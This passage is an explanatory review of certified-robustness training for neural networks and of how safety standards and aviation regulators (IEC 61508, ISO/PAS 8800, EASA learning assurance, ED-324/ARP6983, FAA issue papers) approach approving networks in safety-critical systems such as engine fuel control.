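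Accuracy and robustness rose together, so the first network was not at a fundamental limit. The gain was largest for the largest certificates. On 400 classes of ImageNet, making the layers four times as wide also raised normal accuracy from 40.5 to 51.7 per cent and certified accuracy, at a distance of 1, from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. Adding layers helped less, and certified accuracy stopped rising after 64 layers.

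Poorly chosen settings have also exaggerated the performance lost to verifiability. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched for good settings for several interval-based methods, with 300 trials for each. CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, gained nearly 6 points of normal accuracy on CIFAR-10 over the best published results. On TinyImageNet, a newer method called MTL-IBP gained about 2 points in both normal and certified accuracy. For changes of 8/255, though, they found only marginal progress since interval training began, so poor settings do not seem to be the main obstacle there.

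Published accuracies may be too high because researchers in this field commonly choose settings using results on the test images, as De Palma did. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images, every method they tested did worse. Comparisons between methods are also sensitive to the experimental setup. De Palma's method proved robustness for 64.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 in his own experiments, but for 59.8 per cent when Melis and colleagues ran it with their software and a different teacher.

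### Paying in computing, data or upkeep

Many of these improvements recover accuracy by using more of some other resource. Hu and colleagues' two-billion-parameter network certifies 3.6 percentage points more of ImageNet than an earlier design that also used no generated images, but it has 23 times as many parameters. At two bytes each, these parameters take up about 4 GB, eight times the memory of the flight management computer mentioned earlier. Such a network needs only one run to certify an answer, so most of the expense is in training and hardware.

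Much of the computing time for interval-trained networks goes to verification, after training and before deployment. De Palma's CIFAR-10 network for changes of 2/255 took four and a half hours to train on one graphics processor, plus 37 minutes for its teacher. Verifying it on the 10,000 test images would take about 30 hours, compared with 20 for a less accurate version trained without the teacher. The estimate for ImageNet64 is 14 days. Some of this time is unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit for each image from 1,000 seconds to 100 and reached the same conclusions about which settings were best, while the total time for one method fell from 1,311 hours to 208.

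If a developer freezes a network, someone has to collect new data, retrain it and repeat the proofs once the engine has worn too far. Thirty hours of computing is a short time for an aircraft programme, but new approval could take far longer. A Safety Net, described earlier, needs extra memory to handle its network's mistakes. Projection layers add computation during operation, which matters if the controller must respond within a tenth of a second.

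The developer can check for an unavoidable loss of accuracy before training. If two engine readings differ by 0.02 and their correct fuel flows differ by 0.3, the target has a slope of at least 15, and a network whose slope is limited to less than that will make errors there. For a classifier, the developer can measure the distance between the closest examples with different labels. If the classifier must withstand changes of 0.1 and two such examples are 0.15 apart, no network can meet the requirement for both. The developer would then have to accept the loss, ask for less robustness, or add a sensor that distinguishes the two cases.

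If the check finds no conflict, a large loss of accuracy more likely comes from the training method, the amount of data or the bounds. A small controller may not need certified training. Verifiers have proved many requirements for the ACAS Xu networks, which were not trained for verifiability, so those proofs involved no loss of accuracy.

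## What regulators and standards accept

The York researchers reported that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, restricted neural networks to SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, but the standard's wording is narrower. Part 3 of the 2010 edition, which grades software techniques for each SIL, marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SILs 2 to 4 and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1. The entry concerns AI that predicts and corrects faults in a system. It does not name neural networks or cover a network that directly controls a valve. Developers may still use a technique marked "not recommended" if they justify it and the assessor agrees.

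Even so, Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues wrote in *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (2024) that the traditional rules do not permit AI in safety circuits. One of them works for TÜV Nord, which assesses such systems. A developer who disagreed with an assessor on this point would have little to cite, since the 2010 edition lists no accepted techniques for building a network.

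IEC 61508 treats random hardware faults and systematic faults differently. For random hardware faults, engineers calculate how often the finished system will fail dangerously. For systematic faults, such as programming mistakes, they mainly follow the techniques prescribed for the SIL. A bad weight is a systematic fault, so the process-based requirements apply to it. Installing a second copy of the network would not help, because both copies would give the same wrong output.

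### Newer documents for industry and road vehicles

As a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) offers guidance on AI in safety systems but sets no requirements. It classifies AI partly by whether the network makes decisions inside a safety function, only diagnoses faults there, serves as a development tool, or stays outside the safety function. Klüver and colleagues expect developers to justify a network more easily if it only diagnoses faults, runs alongside a conventional safety function, or helps engineers during development.

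The report also sorts AI into three classes: AI that existing safety standards are enough to assess, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. There is a good case for putting the two-rule fuel controller described earlier in the first class because its limits are easy to check, but not for putting a network that detects pedestrians there.

The protective measures in TR 5469 include a supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits and a detector that switches to a backup. Klüver and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in machinery, where a second channel tests the main one and can put the machine in a safe state.

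Klüver and colleagues also suggest that restricting developers to certain methods might help, for example through rules for special kinds of neural network. Their suggestion is close to the York idea of a constrained network, but they add that someone still has to work out how to establish the required properties. ISO and IEC have been developing TR 5469 into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still a draft in 2025.

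For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) supplements the existing standards on electronic faults and on hazards that arise without a fault. The developer must write an assurance argument for the AI system, supported by evidence about its data, design, testing and operation. This argument is closer to a safety case than IEC 61508's lists of techniques are. A proof about the finished network can serve as evidence in the argument. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

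### EASA's learning assurance

Aviation has gone furthest in working out what evidence a network needs. EASA developed its approach in a joint study with Daedalean, a company that makes camera-based aids for pilots. The central idea is learning assurance. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe it in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* as development assurance adapted to learning from data. Developers carry out planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process. The resulting network should meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, cope with new inputs and withstand disturbances.

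Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. For the small fuel network, the work might go like this:

1. Engineers write the network's requirements and define its operational domain, for example thrust demands from 0 to 1 and air temperatures from 0 to 0.7.
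2. They collect data, check that the data are correct and cover the whole domain, and set some aside for testing.
3. They train the network and measure its performance on the independent data. They also calculate how much worse it could do on new inputs, and check that small disturbances do not upset it.
4. They convert the network into the form that the flight computer will run, and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
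5. They install it and test the whole system against the original requirements.

The fourth step catches errors that tests on the training computer would miss. Suppose training sets the first output weight to 1.476, but the flight computer stores weights in steps of 0.1 and rounds it to 1.5. At a thrust of 0.8 and a temperature of 0.5, this raises the fuel flow from 0.986 to 1.0. If the limit at that point is 0.99, the installed network exceeds it even though the trained network did not.

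Kurd and Kelly's lifecycle was also W-shaped, but its second V allowed the network to keep learning in service, within limits, whereas EASA's second V puts a frozen network into the aircraft.

Learning assurance combines process evidence, such as records of where the data came from, with product evidence, such as the trained network's robustness. In a paper for the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) justified the emphasis on data by arguing that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process. That is true of a network's accuracy but not of every safety property. For example, the earlier proof that the small network never starves the engine's flame depends on three of the network's nine parameters and holds whatever data produced them.

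Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA does not specify which tools or processes developers should use to meet the objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal methods and runtime monitors among the techniques under exploration as means of compliance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* presents its combination of a network and stored table entries as another route, on the grounds that no finite test set can establish correct behaviour over a very large input space.

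EASA is stricter about where developers may use a network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks below levels A and B, trained by supervised learning before they enter service. Supervised learning means training on examples with known answers, as in the fuel network. Developers also may not assign a network a lower level simply because it is a small part of a larger system. This appears to limit the benefit of a guard, because developers cannot assume that a network needs less rigorous development even if a proven monitor blocks every dangerous command.

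### The first proposed European rules

The concept papers that set out learning assurance are not binding law. EASA can already apply them to individual projects through special conditions, but it is still preparing general rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

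The proposal covers EASA's AI Levels 1 and 2, but not Level 3. These levels describe how much authority people give the system and are separate from the software levels A to E. At Level 1, the AI helps a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can act by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, it acts with little or no human involvement. A network that set an engine's fuel valve ten times a second would probably belong in Level 3, because no pilot could check each command. If so, the proposal would not cover the highly dependable role that Kurd and Kelly had in mind.

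In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to Level 3 and adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the issue's opening chapters, explains that the framework also covers hybrids of symbolic AI and machine learning. SCANN would probably count as a hybrid because its learning adjusts readable fuzzy rules. Those rules would also help with "development explainability", the technical understanding that engineers and assessors need.

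According to the same post, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and aims to keep the remaining uncertainty within bounds. Developers cannot trace a weight to a requirement, so they describe precisely the conditions the system can handle and show that it operates within them. EASA calls this description a "proxy" for traceability.

The proxy is weaker than the trace it replaces. The altered fuel network's output jumps well inside the operational domain, so defining the domain does not reveal the jump. Limiting how steeply the output can change could partly make up for the missing trace.

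Under proposed Issue 3, an EASA board could also lower the required assurance level by one step if an applicant demonstrates that its AI has a net safety benefit. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. If it applied to the next most severe class, some level B functions could move to level C, where EASA already accepts neural networks.

### A joint standard that is still a draft

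EASA and the FAA both accept DO-178C for conventional software, so manufacturers do not have to prove the same thing twice. Industry and regulators have worked since 2019 on an equivalent for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International had hoped to publish it jointly in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. An earlier SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments.

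*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, outlines the seventh draft of the standard of the same name. Developers begin with a conventional hazard assessment. If it puts the function above level C, they cannot use the standard. Otherwise they define a "machine learning constituent", which is one or more networks together with the data processing they need. They then work through objectives for its requirements, data, design, training, verification and installation, which are more demanding for more severe hazards. The first issue leaves out security and human factors, and a later one should cover reinforcement learning.

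The draft treats a network, once it is installed, as ordinary software, which is either correct and approved or incorrect and not approved. But the presentation also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted rate of error. These two views are compatible only if "correct" means meeting the requirement. A network that misses one runway sign in ten would be correct if the system requirement allowed that many misses, as it did in Pai's earlier example of a taxiing alert.

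EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* calls ED-324 a "Process Standard". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft puts more emphasis on how developers work than on evaluating the network they install. The York researchers made the same complaint about the certification requirements of 1996.

This process standard also covers the product, since developers have to verify the trained network and then confirm that it still performs as well on the aircraft's computer. But the objectives guide the work without naming the properties that a particular network must have. Developers have to derive those from the hazards and write them into the network's requirements. If nobody writes a requirement about sudden jumps in fuel flow, a team could meet every objective with the altered network.

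### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA began later than EASA and started from individual projects. A company with a new kind of system proposes how to show that the system is safe. Once the company and the FAA agree on a method, the FAA records it in an "issue paper" for that project. The FAA's 2024 roadmap recommends starting with less critical functions and using existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate.

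In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained network, which Bezzecchi and colleagues list. The FAA expects applicants to turn these characteristics into requirements and show that the installed system meets each one. The last column of the table describes what a constraint or a proof could contribute.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Contribution of a constraint or proof |
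|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones in the data | Little, unless the permitted band is narrow |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational domain | Output limits can cover both |
| Expected error | Statistical estimate of the error in use | Little; this needs representative data |
| Level of confidence | Statistical measure of how good the output is | Little; a certified radius shows only that an answer is stable |
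| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes | A steepness limit bounds this directly |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | None |

A York-style argument is well suited to sensitivity. With a steepness limit of 5, an applicant could rule out the altered network without testing it. The FAA's definition of behaviour is less useful, because under it outputs are intended if the input is within the domain and unintended otherwise. The altered network's jump is intended behaviour by that definition, so the applicant would need a requirement on precision or sensitivity to exclude it.

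A US government research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), also calls for general rules, recommending new standards and certification processes for AI. The methods it assessed include monitoring a network in flight.

### What has got through so far

The clearest result of the FAA's route is a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins chose a function at level D, where a failure has only minor effects, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The company submitted a description of the network and its operational domain, the training data and procedure, and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how the network can comply, which is an important step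 but does not by itself certify a product.

Daedalean is seeking approval at a higher level for two systems that use cameras to spot other aircraft: PilotEye, developed with the avionics company Avidyne, and Ailumina Vista, a version for helicopters. Both are intended for level C, and the FAA and EASA are assessing them at the same time, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025). In October 2025, the pilots' association AOPA reported that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation. Daedalean's chief executive expected the company's traffic detector to be the first.

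Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected EASA's first applications to be systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by traffic detection.

| Function | Software level | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended cruising altitude (Collins) | D | FAA has agreed a means of compliance |
| Runway-sign recognition | Up to C | Developers have shown a fit with conventional assurance processes |
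| Traffic detection (Daedalean) | C | Not certified as of October 2025 |
| Runway-overrun warning | Not stated | Dubois expected it among EASA's first approvals |

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. The agency's September 2026 summary of its AI work lists guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved product.

All four functions advise or warn a pilot, so the first applicants in civil aviation have kept networks in the advisory role that Kurd and Kelly wanted to move beyond. The applicants' systems are far more capable than the networks of 2003, especially at interpreting images, but the safety argument can still rely on the pilot's judgement.

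### Learning in service

None of these aviation documents yet provides a way to approve a network that keeps learning in flight. ED-324's first issue excludes such networks. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, and its first approvals will cover only the fixed kind. EASA currently restricts training to the period before service, which also excludes networks that learn in flight.

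European regulators are beginning to consider a wider range of training methods. NPA 2025-07 also covers unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without known answers, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Proposed Issue 3 adds reinforcement learning. Developers can use either method on the ground and then freeze the trained network, so accepting reinforcement learning would not mean allowing a controller to change during a flight.

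The ban on learning in flight removes SCANN's main benefit. Under the present rules, the developer of the two-rule controller would have to choose one value from each permitted range and keep it. The limits would still be useful during development, because they would make it simpler to re-approve a network retrained on the ground. The proof would still hold for any new values within the limits, though engineers would need to repeat the performance tests.

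### How much room constraints have

A developer could use a constraint within all of these frameworks, but mostly as additional evidence. Suppose the two-rule controller, now frozen, goes through learning assurance. Its limits guarantee that the flow stays in a safe band and cannot jump, whatever data the engineers trained it on. The engineers must still document that data, check that it is complete and estimate how well the network generalises, because no document described here would waive those steps in light of the guarantee.

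Some of that extra work is justified, because the proof covers only the hazards that someone identified and doesn't show that the engine uses fuel efficiently. For the hazards it does cover, data records add little. A standard that gave more weight to product evidence could let developers do less data work on properties they had proved and focus it on those that depend on data.

The limit at level C matters more, because the present rules stop at about the point where testing becomes impractical. By the earlier arithmetic, 1,000 systems running in parallel need 12.5 days without a failure to support the target for major failures, but 3.4 years for hazardous ones. Proofs and constraints would be most valuable at levels A and B, which have no agreed guidance. Engine control software is normally at level A, so the York group's application would fall outside ED-324 even with a frozen network.

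The FAA's process is currently the most promising route to approval for a constrained network. An applicant can propose a steepness limit or a proved output range as part of the means of compliance, and the agency has asked for evidence about the installed network. But each agreement covers a particular project. Collins's issue paper concerns advice on cruising altitude, so a company with a constrained fuel controller would have to negotiate its own agreement.
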